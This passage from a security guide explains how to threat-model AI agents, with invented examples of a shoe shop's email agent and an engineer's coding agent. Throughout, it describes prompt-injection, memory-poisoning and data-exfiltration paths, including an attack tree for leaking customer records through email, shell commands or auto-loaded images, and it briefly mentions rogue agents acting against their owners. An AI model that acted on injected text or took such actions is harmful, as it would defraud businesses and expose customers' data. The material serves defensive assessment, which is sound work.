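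Memory can also lose text that should be kept. When a conversation outgrows the context window, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which may omit an instruction. This contributed to 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. If Tom tells his agent never to touch the customer database, the agent may no longer have that instruction later in the conversation. He should therefore also block access to the database in the sandbox settings.

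## How is each trust boundary documented?

The shoe shop now has trust boundaries at its mailbox, the courier's server, Tom's laptop and the agent's notes, each with its own controls. If only one person remembers why a control exists, somebody else may remove it. Tom, for example, might turn on network access to install a package. A boundary record is a written entry for one trust boundary that lists what crosses it, under what authority and with which controls.

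NIST's catalogue of security controls already includes something similar. Under control CA-9, which Open Security Architecture's *CA-09 Internal System Connections* reproduces, an organisation documents the interface, the security and privacy requirements and the nature of the information for each internal connection. The organisation also decides when to end each connection and periodically reviews whether the connection is still needed. Tarleton State University's *CA-9* lists specific details to record, including the connection's purpose, the sensitivity of the data, and technical details such as host names and ports.

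Those entries would describe the shop's mailbox accurately but leave out that strangers write the emails and that an email can lead to a refund. A record for an agent needs extra fields for these facts.

### A record for the email agent

This example assumes that the shop has adopted the limits suggested earlier, such as a key that opens only the order under discussion.

| Field | Why it is there | Entry for incoming email |
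|---|---|---|
| The two sides | Locates the change in trust | The shop's mailbox and the email agent's context |
| Direction | Incoming text and outgoing data need different controls | Inward (replies have their own record) |
| What crosses | Software can block anything not listed | Sender's address, subject and plain text, without attachments |
| Who can write it | The sender may not be the author | Anyone who knows the shop's address, and anyone whose text a customer forwards |
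| Authority used | An attacker would borrow it | A read-only mailbox key, then the agent's permissions to act for Maria |
| Assets reachable | Determines how bad a failure could be | One customer's order, refunds up to $200, the agent's notes |
| Controls, and what enforces them | Somebody has to know where to look when one fails | The order system opens one order. The payment system rejects refunds above $200. Nothing stops an undeserved refund on the sender's own order. |
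| Evidence that they work | Separates working controls from intended ones | On 2 December, a tester used the agent's key to request a second order, and the order system refused. Refund limit untested. |
| What the shop logs | Allows someone to reconstruct an incident | Message number, tool calls, refusals |
| Owner | One person has to respond to changes | Maria |
| Date | Ties the record to a version of the system | 2 December 2026 |
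| Review trigger | Systems change between scheduled reviews | A new tool, model or mail setting, a higher refund limit, or a successful attack |

The "authority" field covers both the key used to fetch the email and the permissions the agent can use after reading it. If the field listed only the key, this boundary would look almost harmless.

The field for controls is harder to fill in than it looks. In Truong-Le and colleagues' review, two people independently coded the same papers and agreed on an attack's main class 79% of the time, but on where a safeguard is enforced only 41% of the time. An assessor reading a vendor's documentation faces much the same problem. An entry such as "access control" is too vague, but a colleague who reads "the order system rejects the key" knows which system to test.

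It also helps to separate controls that block an action from those that only make it less likely. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness for agents, assumes that the model will obey an attacker's text. It then lists the actions that model might try and what stops each one. The harness also has filters that remove strings resembling passwords and mark tool output as untrusted, but *L3M* states that these "are not boundaries" and claims no protection from them. The shop's record likewise leaves out its model's training against prompt injection.

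Even perfect enforcement won't correct badly chosen permissions. If somebody gives an L3M agent access to both a project's source code and any network address, L3M allows it. A reviewer might notice this combination in the fields for authority and reachable assets.

### Four ways of recording boundaries

An annotated data flow diagram is the easiest form to read, because people can follow an email from the mailbox to the agent and on to the payment system. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* recommends including just enough detail to understand the system's security and labeling each arrow with the type of data and the transfer protocol. For an agent, each arrow should also show who can write the content and whose authority the agent uses, but the diagram won't have room for each boundary's tests and owner.

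Readers also can't tell from a diagram that an arrow is missing. In *Every Component Passed Review*, a talk at the 2026 Troopers security conference, Schneider calls a diagram without an agent's internal hand-offs "a component diagram with optimism". Schneider's main example is EchoLeak, where the email system, the search, the model and the connectors could each pass a separate review even though the path through all of them leaked data.

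A matrix makes missing flows harder to overlook. It lists the components along both sides, and each cell describes what passes from the component in the row to the one in the column. Part of the shop's matrix might look like this:

| From / to | Customer | Agent | Order system | Agent's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | – | Emails | Orders, with delivery notes | Nothing |
| Agent | Replies | – | Lookups | New notes |
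| Order system | Confirmations | Order details, with delivery notes | – | Nothing |
| Agent's notes | Nothing | Old notes | Nothing | – |

Somebody has to consider every cell, even if the answer is "nothing". Doing so might lead the shop to notice that a stranger can get text to the agent by typing it into the delivery note at checkout, as well as by sending an email.

This route runs through two cells, though, so a reader has to connect them. If each flow counts as 1 and each empty cell as 0, multiplying the matrix by itself gives the number of two-step routes between any two components. There is one such route from customer to agent, the delivery note. The matrix also grows quickly, since *n* components need *n*(*n* − 1) cells, or 12 for the four components here and 380 for twenty.

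OSSASAI, an open security standard for agent systems, has a similar table that lists what each boundary depends on and what happens if it fails. According to that table, a failure at the boundary around stored data leads to stolen credentials. The standard also describes planted memories that steer a later session, but the table omits this path, which a full matrix would include.

A register has one row for each boundary and one column for each field. Maria can filter it for boundaries that nobody has tested or that have no owner, which is difficult with a drawing. But two boundaries that together form a dangerous path may be forty rows apart, and nothing in the register shows that a boundary has been left out.

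The fourth form is a machine-readable threat model, a structured file that software can check. A team can keep it with the agent's code, so a developer who adds a tool can update both and a colleague can review them together. Threagile, an open-source toolkit, applies risk rules to such a file and generates diagrams and reports. The slide deck *Threagile*, from the security non-profit OWASP, explains that the file also records the trust boundaries and the progress on each risk.

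OWASP's own tool, pytm, uses Python code instead. Version 1.4.1, from November 2026, has elements for language models and agents, and nine threats specific to language models. Its rules can check whether a flow crosses a particular boundary. The tool can also check whether the dates of the threat model file and the code it describes differ by more than a chosen number of days, but a recent date doesn't prove the file is correct.

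Such tools can check only what someone has described. The sample model in pytm's documentation has an arrow for the request from a web server to a language model, but none for the answer. In an agent, that answer may be a tool call, so a team that copied the sample would leave out one of the most important flows. Because pytm runs the conditions in its threat file as code, its documentation warns that an attacker who can change that file could run code on the user's computer, so the file needs protection.

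IriusRisk's *Open Threat Model (OTM)* records each component's trust zone instead of listing boundaries, so a reader infers a boundary wherever a flow connects two zones. Each zone has a trust rating based on how accessible it is. Trust zones suit servers better than text. If the shop's mailbox and its agent are both in the private zone, a stranger's email crosses no boundary when the agent reads it. Somebody could put the mailbox in its own, less trusted zone, but only after noticing the problem. The ratings also need care, since one of the format's published examples gives a public cloud and a private, secured zone the same rating of 10.

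CycloneDX, a standard format for bills of materials, may make threat models easier to exchange. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7, which covers components, services, vulnerabilities and machine learning models. According to its announcement, version 2.0 will add zones, trust boundaries, data flows and design assumptions, with approval expected in December 2026. It will also distinguish an agent's declared behaviour, such as the tools it may call, from its observed behaviour. Each claim will include its author, date, method and evidence, which would suit a boundary record well. However, the announcement is promotional and provides no evidence yet of how well the format works for teams.

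A small company can probably document its trust boundaries with a diagram and a register, giving each arrow in the diagram the same number as its row in the register. A company whose agents change every week has more reason to keep the register with the code and generate the diagram from the register.

### Published lists of boundaries

An assessor can check for missing boundaries against published lists. Truong-Le and colleagues name seven boundaries, while Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and OSSASAI each have four. Schneider divides an agent into five zones and treats every hand-off between them as a boundary. A dash in the table means that a list has no separate boundary for that item, although the source may discuss the risk elsewhere.

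| What passes | Truong-Le and colleagues | Microsoft | Schneider | OSSASAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside content | External content to context, retrieval to agent | – | Input to planning | Inbound identity |
| Users' prompts | – | Human to agent | Input to planning | Inbound identity |
| Settings and policies | – | Human to agent | – | Control plane |
| Actions | Agent to tool, agent to runtime | Agent to tool | Planning to tools | Tool |
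| Memory | Memory to session | – | Tools to memory, memory to planning | Local state |
| Messages between agents | Agent to agent | Agent to agent | Communication between agents | – |
| Packages and releases | Registry to developer | Agent to platform control plane | – | – |

All four lists include a boundary between the agent and its tools. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of AI agents, also emphasises this boundary, along with the point where outside content enters the model's context.

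The lists divide the rest differently, and similar names can be misleading. OSSASAI's "control plane" covers the operator's settings, credentials and approvals, while Microsoft's "platform control plane" covers package registries, release pipelines and audit systems. An assessor who assumed the two matched could leave out either the person who changes the refund limit or the source of the agent's software.

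The direction in which data crosses a boundary also matters. Truong-Le and colleagues list the step where stored memory enters a session, while Schneider also lists the earlier step where a tool's output enters memory. The shop needs to document both steps because it can reject a fraudster's false note when the agent saves or retrieves it.

Using only one list would leave gaps. Microsoft mentions poisoned memory as a threat but has no boundary for it. OSSASAI has no boundary for a request that passes from agent A to agent B to agent C. Schneider's list includes one, along with the rule of thumb that another agent deserves only as much trust as the least trustworthy input it reads. By that rule, the shop's payment agent should trust a message from the email agent no more than a stranger's email.

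None of the four has a separate boundary between the agent's answer and the software that displays it, which is where the data left in EchoLeak. Schneider partly covers this boundary by asking whether an attacker can reach any outbound path. None of the four has a separate entry for files that the agent writes and another program later runs, such as the settings file in Tom's code editor.

Schneider's zones are probably the best place to start, because they come with questions for each hand-off. An assessor can then add the operator's settings, the software supply chain, displayed answers and files that other programs run. The questions need editing before use, because Schneider treats any answer other than "yes" as a gap, even where "yes" indicates the problem, as when asking whether unvalidated tool output can write to lasting memory.

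### How much detail is enough?

NIST's *Managing the Security of Information Exchanges* (2021) calls for more planning and documentation when an exchange is riskier. Under its example policy, people can email low-impact information without a formal agreement, but sharing moderate-impact information through a file service requires some planning and at least one agreement.

NIST's guidance excludes browsing public websites because public information may not need protection. But prompt injection can make a public page one of an agent's riskiest sources. The shop should therefore assess what each flow could cause the agent to do, as well as what information it could leak.

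Grouping similar connections reduces the number of records. Tarleton State University lets a system's owner authorise such connections as a group. For an agent, two flows can reasonably share a record if the same people can write the content and the agent uses the same authority and can reach the same assets. Ten read-only lookups on one server might share a record, while the refund tool on that server needs its own.

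A full record makes sense wherever untrusted content enters or a highly ranked asset is within reach. For other boundaries, one line naming the two sides, the content that crosses and the owner may be enough. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* describes an even shorter method, in which a developer draws the feature, marks untrusted input and trust boundaries, imagines the worst cases and opens follow-up issues for them. This works for many small changes, and the issues appear in the work list developers already check.

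### Stopping the records from becoming paperwork

A common and reasonable objection is that people will fill in these fields once to satisfy an auditor and then forget them. One of the remaining risks Microsoft lists for the toolkit is that the documented controls may not match the actual deployment. The toolkit blocks nothing without a policy, so Microsoft also supplies two commands that check what the toolkit is enforcing.

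A record that copies a safeguard from a paper or a product page may describe one that nobody has shown to work. Researchers had tested fewer than half of the safeguard-attack pairings in Truong-Le and colleagues' review. Protection was strong in 32 of the tested pairings, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

The best reply to the objection is for each entry to name a repeatable test. OSSASAI does this for all 16 of its security properties, but the tests vary in quality. One checks that software blocks connections to unapproved destinations, which gives a clear result. Another tries known prompt injections and checks that the agent's behaviour doesn't change. A model could pass that test and still fail against a new attack, as CAISI's tailored attacks showed.

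A test should also reach the control it is meant to check. If the shop emails its agent a request for another customer's order and the model doesn't act on it, the order system never receives a request, so the test provides no evidence about that system's limit. The tester in the example record avoided this problem by using the agent's key directly. A second run with the control switched off, in a safe copy of the system, is also useful. If the result is the same, the test isn't measuring the control.

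The result covers only the route the tester tried. *Agent libOS* (2026), a paper on software for running agents, notes that a refusal by its own permission checks doesn't show that every other route to the same effect is closed. Microsoft gives the example of a rule that blocks a tool by name, which fails if somebody registers the tool under another name. The shop's evidence field should therefore name the exact request, the account and the system that refused it.

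Unit tests can check a limit that ordinary software enforces, since the payment system should reject a $201 refund every time. Schneider argues that unit tests "prove nothing" about agents because the same input can produce different output, but this is a better criticism of tests on the model itself, which need many attempts. If an attack fails *n* times in a row and the attempts are independent, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This upper limit is 14% after 20 failed attempts and 1% after about 300, and it applies only to the attack that the shop tried.

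If nobody has tested a control, the owner should write "untested", as Maria did for the refund limit, and the assessor should judge the risk as though the control weren't there.

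## How does the map produce a list of threats?

Once the shoe shop has a register of its trust boundaries, it can ask what might go wrong at each one. Someone who answers from memory will mostly list the attacks they think of that day. STRIDE, the six threat categories that Kohnfelder and Garg gave Microsoft's product teams in 1999, makes the search more systematic.

### STRIDE on one flow

The letters in STRIDE stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Hernan and colleagues pair each category with a property that a secure system should have, and Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives short definitions. The last column applies the categories to email from customers.

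| Category | Meaning | Property at risk | Threat from an incoming email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Authentication | An email signed "Maria" tells the agent to skip the returns check, and the model believes it |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Integrity | Hidden text turns a request to answer a question into a request to change a delivery address |
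| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Non-repudiation | A customer denies asking for a cancellation, and the log shows only that the agent acted for Maria |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to the wrong party | Confidentiality | A question about a parcel gets the agent to quote another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Availability | Very long emails use up the month's allowance for model calls |
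| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | Authorisation | A stranger who can't pay refunds gets the agent to pay one |

One attack can fit several categories. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems*, for example, lists prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering. Hernan and colleagues advise teams not to worry much about terminology, and they welcome a little redundancy. That is sensible while a team is collecting threats, since duplicates are quick to delete. Before ranking the threats, though, the shop should merge entries that describe the same attack and the same harm, because otherwise a single hostile email could take up several of the top places in the list.

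### Each component or each flow?

In STRIDE-per-element, a team goes through the diagram one element at a time. Hernan and colleagues apply all six STRIDE categories to a process, but only spoofing and repudiation to an external entity. For data stores and data flows, they check for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

The part of the shop in the earlier matrix has one external entity (the customer), two processes (the agent and the order system), one data store (the notes) and eight flows. That makes 2 + 12 + 3 + 24 = 41 possible threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What Does STRIDE Have to Do with Threat Modeling* also checks data stores for repudiation, because an attacker may flood a log to hide an action. Including that check would bring the total to 42.

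Many of these threats will be trivial. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for a tiny diagram and says that many or most of them aren't meaningful. After dismissing 30 entries, a team may dismiss the next one too quickly.

The development guidelines from UC Davis mention a second variant, STRIDE-per-interaction, in which the team examines a flow together with its sender and receiver, as the table above does. A flow on its own would get only three of the six STRIDE categories, but the customer who sends the email adds spoofing and repudiation, and the agent that reads it adds elevation of privilege. In *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, Sion, Wuyts and colleagues treat the two variants as fundamentally different.

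The second variant is the better default for agents, because the danger of a piece of text depends on who wrote it and what its reader can do. A hostile email does nothing in the mailbox, but it could cost the shop money once a model with a refund tool reads it.

A team also has to decide which flows it can skip. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare system, defines eight trust zones. It treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. Hernan and colleagues would still examine flows inside a boundary, but less closely. Their rule is safer for agents, because a stranger's text can pass from the email agent to its notes even if both are in the same zone.

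### MAESTRO's seven layers

Several newer methods add threats that STRIDE doesn't name. One is MAESTRO, which Huang introduced in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). It divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each. These are examples for the shop.

| Layer | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Someone planted a hidden weakness in the rented model during training |
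| 2. Data operations | An altered policy document misleads the agent |
| 3. Agent frameworks | A library inside the agent's software contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | A thief breaks into the server and copies the payment key |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The monitoring screen shows customers' addresses to all staff |
| 6. Security and compliance | An AI filter for fraudulent email learns to let some of it through |
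| 7. Agent ecosystem | A fake courier agent poses as the real one |

MAESTRO is broader than STRIDE. It covers attacks on training data, for instance, and agents whose goals drift from what their owner intended.

*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security company Bishop Fox, applies both methods to an agent that books flights. When the agent only looks things up in a company database, Bishop Fox finds STRIDE sufficient, because an ordinary program in its place would face much the same threats. When the agent also deals with outside vendors, the layers help identify further threats, such as text in a vendor's file that leads the agent to treat a purchase as already approved.

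The layers are less useful for sorting threats. Bishop Fox puts the same threat, an agent with excessive permissions over approval data, in layer 6 at one point and in layer 4 at another. An assessor who treats the layers as a checklist can ignore this inconsistency, but two teams that count threats by layer may get quite different totals. The Cloud Security Alliance has also built the layers into a tool that scans an agent's code, so that teams can repeat the analysis as the code changes (*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*).

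### ASTRIDE and automated diagram reading

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe tool calls. The new category is a useful reminder of these attacks, but it overlaps with the others because it mostly describes how the attacker did it, while the original six describe what goes wrong. For example, a hostile email that makes an agent leak an address belongs under both A and I (information disclosure).

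ASTRIDE also automates the search for threats. The user supplies a picture of a data flow diagram. Several vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, each list threats, affected components and suggested fixes. A reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, then merges the lists.

Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 machine-generated diagrams with annotated threats to train and evaluate the vision-language models. They used two-thirds for training, one-sixth for validation and one-sixth, or about 200, for testing. Their main measure is loss, which indicates how far a model's output is from the annotations. Loss was consistently higher on the validation diagrams than on the training ones, sometimes about three times as high. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the models partly learned the peculiarities of their training examples.

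The other evidence consists of sample outputs. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in a diagram. Afterwards it also found poisoned context and an unsafe tool call, and it suggested more detailed fixes.

Training made the lists longer and more specific, at least in the published examples. But Bandara and colleagues don't report what share of the threats in the test diagrams ASTRIDE found or how many of its findings were wrong. They mention real-world diagrams but give no scores for them, and they don't compare ASTRIDE with a human assessor working from the same diagrams. They therefore give little support for their conclusion that it "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification".

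### Scenarios and attack trees

In a scenario method, the analyst follows one attack through the whole system. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) starts with the ways an attacker could get content into the system and traces each one through the five zones described earlier, asking at every step what could go wrong and what happens if the controls fail. He turns the most dangerous scenarios into attack trees and then looks for ways around each control.

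An attack tree puts the harm at the top and the steps that lead to it underneath. Some steps are alternatives, while others must all succeed. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, build one for a developer who runs a booking service and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to answer customer email. A malicious customer wants other customers' records. In simplified form, the tree looks like this:

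- **Harm:** the malicious customer obtains other customers' records. This requires both of the following.
  - **Manipulate the model**, through instructions hidden in an email attachment.
  - **Get the records out**, by any one of these routes:
    - a shell command that sends them to an outside server
    - an email
    - an image address that the developer's chat app loads automatically
    - a link that the developer has to click

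Unlike a flat list of threats, the tree shows which controls would matter most. Blocking only the shell command leaves three other ways out, but a control that reliably closed all four would stop the attack even if the model obeyed every hidden instruction.

Trees take time to build, so Van hamme and colleagues recommend focusing on the most serious harms. A tree also includes only what its author knows about, but a team that learns of a new way to leak data can immediately see where to add it.

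### Attack catalogues as a check

A team can use a catalogue of known attacks to find threats it forgot. For each entry, the team points to a threat already on its list, adds one, or explains why the entry doesn't apply. This check probably works best after the team has made its own list, because people who start from a catalogue may stop when they reach its end.

OWASP publishes a Top 10 list of risks for applications that use language models and another for agents. These are the ten agentic risks, as Schneider lists them, and the places the shop might look for each.

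| OWASP entry | Where the shop might look |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Instructions in customers' emails |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | Refunds that are within the limit but undeserved |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent's use of Maria's authority |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Updates to MCP packages |
| Unexpected code execution | Tom's coding agent, since the email agent can't run code |
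| Memory and context poisoning | The agent's notes |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Requests from the email agent to the payment agent |
| Cascading failures | One false note that affects hundreds of replies |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A misleading summary that persuades Maria to approve a refund |
| Rogue agents | Actions that neither Maria nor an attacker asked for |

The STRIDE table for incoming email doesn't list threats from a package update or a misleading summary, because those arrive through other flows. If the shop hasn't listed them anywhere, it may have left a flow out of its diagram.

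OWASP's entries are too broad to serve as threats. Maria can't tell from "Memory and context poisoning" which store a stranger can influence or what the agent might do as a result. Schneider labels the steps in an attack tree with OWASP's entries, then follows an OWASP document that links each entry to requirements in AIUC-1, an audited security standard for agents. OWASP cautions that such a link "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", so an agent that meets the requirement may still be open to the attack.

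MITRE ATLAS is more fine-grained because it catalogues attackers' techniques. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), another study of a healthcare assistant, combined ATLAS with OWASP's list of risks for language models and with ordinary infrastructure threats, then assigned the attacks to eight boundaries in the system. An assessor who does the same can spot a boundary with suspiciously few attacks.

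On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of a new catalogue of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102; Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It organises them by type of machine learning, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index of them. The previous edition, from 2025, introduced the general index of attacks and mitigations.

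An index gives each attack a fixed reference, which helps when the shop and a supplier use different names for the same attack. The draft is also meant to provide a common language for later guides to assessing and managing security. It is open for comment until 18 December and may change, so anyone who cites an entry now should record the version. An assessor still has to work out which attacks could reach which assets.

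### Does STRIDE fail for agents?

Huang argues that STRIDE needs considerable additions because it doesn't address unpredictable decisions, attacks on machine learning or interactions between agents. Schneider objects that a team reviewing one component at a time may approve every step of an attack, and he uses EchoLeak as an example.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in STRIDE's favour in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. They applied it to OpenClaw's three main trust boundaries. At each boundary, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows and which part of the software stands between the two. From the answers, they identified five classes of weakness and wrote rules to search source code for each.

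The rules are based on 229 published flaws in OpenClaw and were tested on 217 later ones. One code scanner found 75.1% of the later flaws with the new rules and 13.8% with its standard security rules. Another found 66.8% with the new rules and 21.7% with its standard ones.

STRIDE can therefore help people find real flaws in an agent's software, many of which are familiar programming errors. But the rules also drew on earlier flaws in the same project, so the results don't show how much STRIDE itself contributed. The rules raised many false alarms on live code. More importantly for this dispute, the study leaves out the failures that most concern STRIDE's critics, those that depend on the model's judgment.

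Shostack + Friends argue that the four questions of threat modelling still work for AI systems. This is easier to defend than the same claim about STRIDE, since the questions don't require a particular way of finding threats.

The fraudster's false note about VIP orders is a good test of both approaches. The middle column of the table below shows a narrow review of each component. The right-hand column shows STRIDE applied to each flow, after someone has recorded who could have written the content and whose authority the agent uses.

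| Step | Component review | Flow review |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The fraudster's email reaches the agent | Passes, because the mailbox key is read-only | Anyone could have written this, so it should carry no authority |
| 2. The agent saves the claim as a note | Passes, because only the agent can write notes | Tampering: a stranger's text enters a store that the agent relies on |
| 3. Three weeks later, the agent retrieves the note | Passes, because nobody has altered it since | Spoofing: the stranger's text looks like the shop's own rule |
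| 4. The agent pays a refund without a return | Passes, because the token is valid and the amount is under $200 | Elevation of privilege: a stranger's text decides how the agent uses Maria's authority |

Schneider is right that the narrow review misses the attack. A better reviewer might catch it at step 2 by asking both who has an account on the store and who can influence the notes, but nothing in STRIDE prompts the second question.

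The flow review catches the attack at three steps if the text stays labeled with its author. At step 3, the assessor has to record the author as "anyone who emails the shop". If the assessor writes "the agent" instead, the review misses the threat. So STRIDE works here, but only on a diagram with more information than the classic method requires. Schneider nearly agrees. He writes that EchoLeak looks compliant when STRIDE is applied to each component, but not when it is applied to the attack path.

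Another weakness of the flow review is that it lists one attack as three separate entries. The shop might respond to the last entry by lowering the refund limit but leave the false note in place, where it could still mislead customers. An attack tree would connect the entries. For a system like the shop's, it is sensible to apply STRIDE to flows labelled with author and authority, then draw attack trees for any threats that reach a highly ranked asset.

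Accidents need a separate look, because most of STRIDE's categories suggest an attacker. Van hamme and colleagues describe a case with no attacker, in which a routine request from the developer leads the model to write a database update without the condition that limits it to certain records. The update corrupts customers' bookings and can trigger mistaken refunds.

### From threats to ranked risks

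NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) rates likelihood and impact on five levels from very low to very high. One of its example tables combines the chance of an attempt or accident with the chance that harm follows to give an overall likelihood. Another combines the overall likelihood with the impact to give a level of risk. The tables give these results for the shop, using invented ratings.

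| Threat | Attempt or accident | Harm follows | Overall likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email gets the agent to leak many customers' orders, using a key that opens them all | High | High | High | High | High |
| The same threat, with a key that opens one order | High | Very low | Low | High | Low |
| A false note leads to undeserved refunds | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
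| A flood of long emails uses up the model allowance | Low | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The agent refunds an order twice by mistake | High | Very high | Very high | Low | Low |

The first two rows show how a control affects residual risk. The order system now rejects the extra requests, though the shop hasn't made the model harder to fool or an attack less likely.

For a threat with several steps, the assessor needs a rule for combining the steps' ratings. Van hamme and colleagues use three grades each for likelihood and impact, effectively scored from 1 to 3. They rate alternative routes by the easiest one, since an attacker would choose it, and steps that must all succeed by the hardest one.

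In the OpenClaw example, manipulating the model and getting the records out both score 3, as does the impact, so the risk is min(3, 3) × 3 = 9, the maximum. Running shell commands in a sandbox without network access doesn't change this, because the email tool works outside the sandbox and the chat app still loads images. With the sandbox in place, restricting email recipients and removing suspicious addresses from the agent's replies lowers the score for every way of getting the records out to 1, so the risk falls to min(3, 1) × 3 = 3.

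This rule can underestimate the risk when several routes are each moderately likely to succeed. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries them all has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7³), but the rule gives only 30%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise looking at the full set of routes as well as the easiest one.

*ATAG* (2025) relies less on judgement. It multiplies the success rate of attacks on an agent by the agent's number of interactions, a rough estimate of impact. A measured success rate is better than a guess, but the number of interactions is a doubtful estimate of impact. The shop's payment agent, for example, takes requests from only one other agent, yet its own account can pay refunds of up to $5,000.

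Copying a severity score from a catalogue is also risky. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scores an attack that wastes a model's allowance higher in one deployment than in the general list, because the attacker in that deployment needs no special privileges.

### Likelihood when the attacker can retry

NIST defines likelihood as the chance of an attempt over a stated period, but tests of models often measure the chance that one attempt succeeds. Using one measure instead of the other can completely change how threats are ranked.

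Suppose a hostile email has a 1% chance of working and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* emails works is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 14% for 15 emails and 87% for 200. NIST's guide also gives its levels number ranges, in which 0 to 4 is very low and 80 to 95 is high. An assessor who reads these as percentages would rate the chance of harm as very low when considering one email and high when considering 200. For the leak in the first row of the risk table, changing only the number of emails considered moves the risk from low to high.

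CAISI's repeated tests showed that real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure may be lower. But an attacker can also learn from each failure and improve the next email. Hernan and colleagues warned in 2006 that attackers will deliberately create the conditions for a flaw that would otherwise appear one time in a billion.

The shop also doesn't know how many attempts to expect. Sending an email costs almost nothing, and a limit on messages per address won't stop someone who creates new addresses.

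Van hamme and colleagues avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping the likelihood of manipulating the model at "high" regardless of other controls, because the agent has to read customers' emails. The ranking then depends on what a manipulated agent can reach, which the shop can test more reliably. This may overstate the risk for a company that nobody attacks, but that is safer than understating it.

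Accidents accumulate in a similar way. If the agent handles 60 emails a day and mistakenly pays a second refund for one in every 10,000, the shop should expect about two such refunds a year.

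## What does a full assessment look like for one agent?

Priya is a support engineer at a small company that sells booking software to dentists. The example and its ratings are invented, but the products and threat models discussed are real. Priya wants an agent on her laptop to help with bug reports. It would read and send mail from her mailbox, fetch web pages, read the company's issue tracker, read and write files in one project folder, and run shell commands. Her colleague Daniel has to assess it.

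Daniel starts by asking Priya how she would use the agent. Suppose a dentist emails to say that the calendar crashes on leap days. The agent reads the email, finds a matching issue, looks up the error online, reproduces the crash in the project folder, fixes the code and replies to the dentist. Every tool has a use, so Daniel can't just remove the ones that look dangerous.

The interview also reveals details that a list of tools would miss. Anyone can file an issue in the tracker, but the agent can't post there. The project folder contains copies of real customers' records, which Priya uses to reproduce bugs. A script has removed the free-text notes from the copies. Her home directory contains an access token for publishing code.

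### Assets and flows

| Asset | Where it is | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Home directory | A stranger alters the software that every dentist runs |
| Customer records | Project folder | Patients' appointments become public |
| Mailbox | Mail server | Years of customers' messages leak |
| Source code | Project folder | An attacker studies it for flaws |
| Power to send mail | Mail tool | A customer receives a false promise in Priya's name |
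| Power to run commands and change files | Shell and file tool | The agent deletes work or installs a hostile program |

Daniel then draws the data flow diagram and finds 11 flows that cross a trust boundary. He checks each against the six STRIDE categories, which gives 66 cells, and keeps 12 of them.

| Flow | Who determines the content | Threats kept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Priya | None |
| Answer | The model | None |
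| Mail in | Anyone | Spoofing: a stranger poses as a colleague. Elevation of privilege: hostile text picks the agent's next action. |
| Mail out | The model | Disclosure: records or old messages reach an outsider. Repudiation: Priya denies a promise the agent made in her name. |
| Web request | The model | Disclosure: data leaves inside a web address or an upload |
| Web response | Whoever can edit the page | Elevation of privilege, as with mail |
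| Issue text | Anyone with an account | Elevation of privilege, as with mail |
| File read | Priya and her colleagues | None |
| File write | The model | Tampering: the agent damages the code. Elevation of privilege: a planted script runs later with all of Priya's permissions. |
| Shell command | The model | Tampering: a command deletes files anywhere. Disclosure: a command reads the token. Elevation of privilege: a downloaded program runs as Priya. |
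| Shell output | Programs on the laptop | None |

He also writes down why he dismissed the other 54, so that somebody can disagree.

| Category | Cells dismissed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 10 | Either the agent gives the author no authority, so a false name gains nothing, or the attacker would already need control of the laptop |
| Tampering | 9 | Changing text on its way requires control of the laptop or broken encryption. Text that was hostile from the start is under elevation of privilege. |
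| Repudiation | 10 | A log on a company server records every prompt, tool call and result |
| Information disclosure | 8 | The data goes only to Priya, her laptop or the model provider, whose contract covers it |
| Denial of service | 11 | If the agent stops, Priya does the work herself, and a monthly cap limits the bill |
| Elevation of privilege | 6 | The flow gives nobody new powers, or any outside text in it arrived earlier by mail, web or issue |

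Several of these reasons could stop being true. For example, Priya's agent displays its answers as plain text. If she switched to an app that loads images, an attacker could use the answer to send data out, as in EchoLeak.

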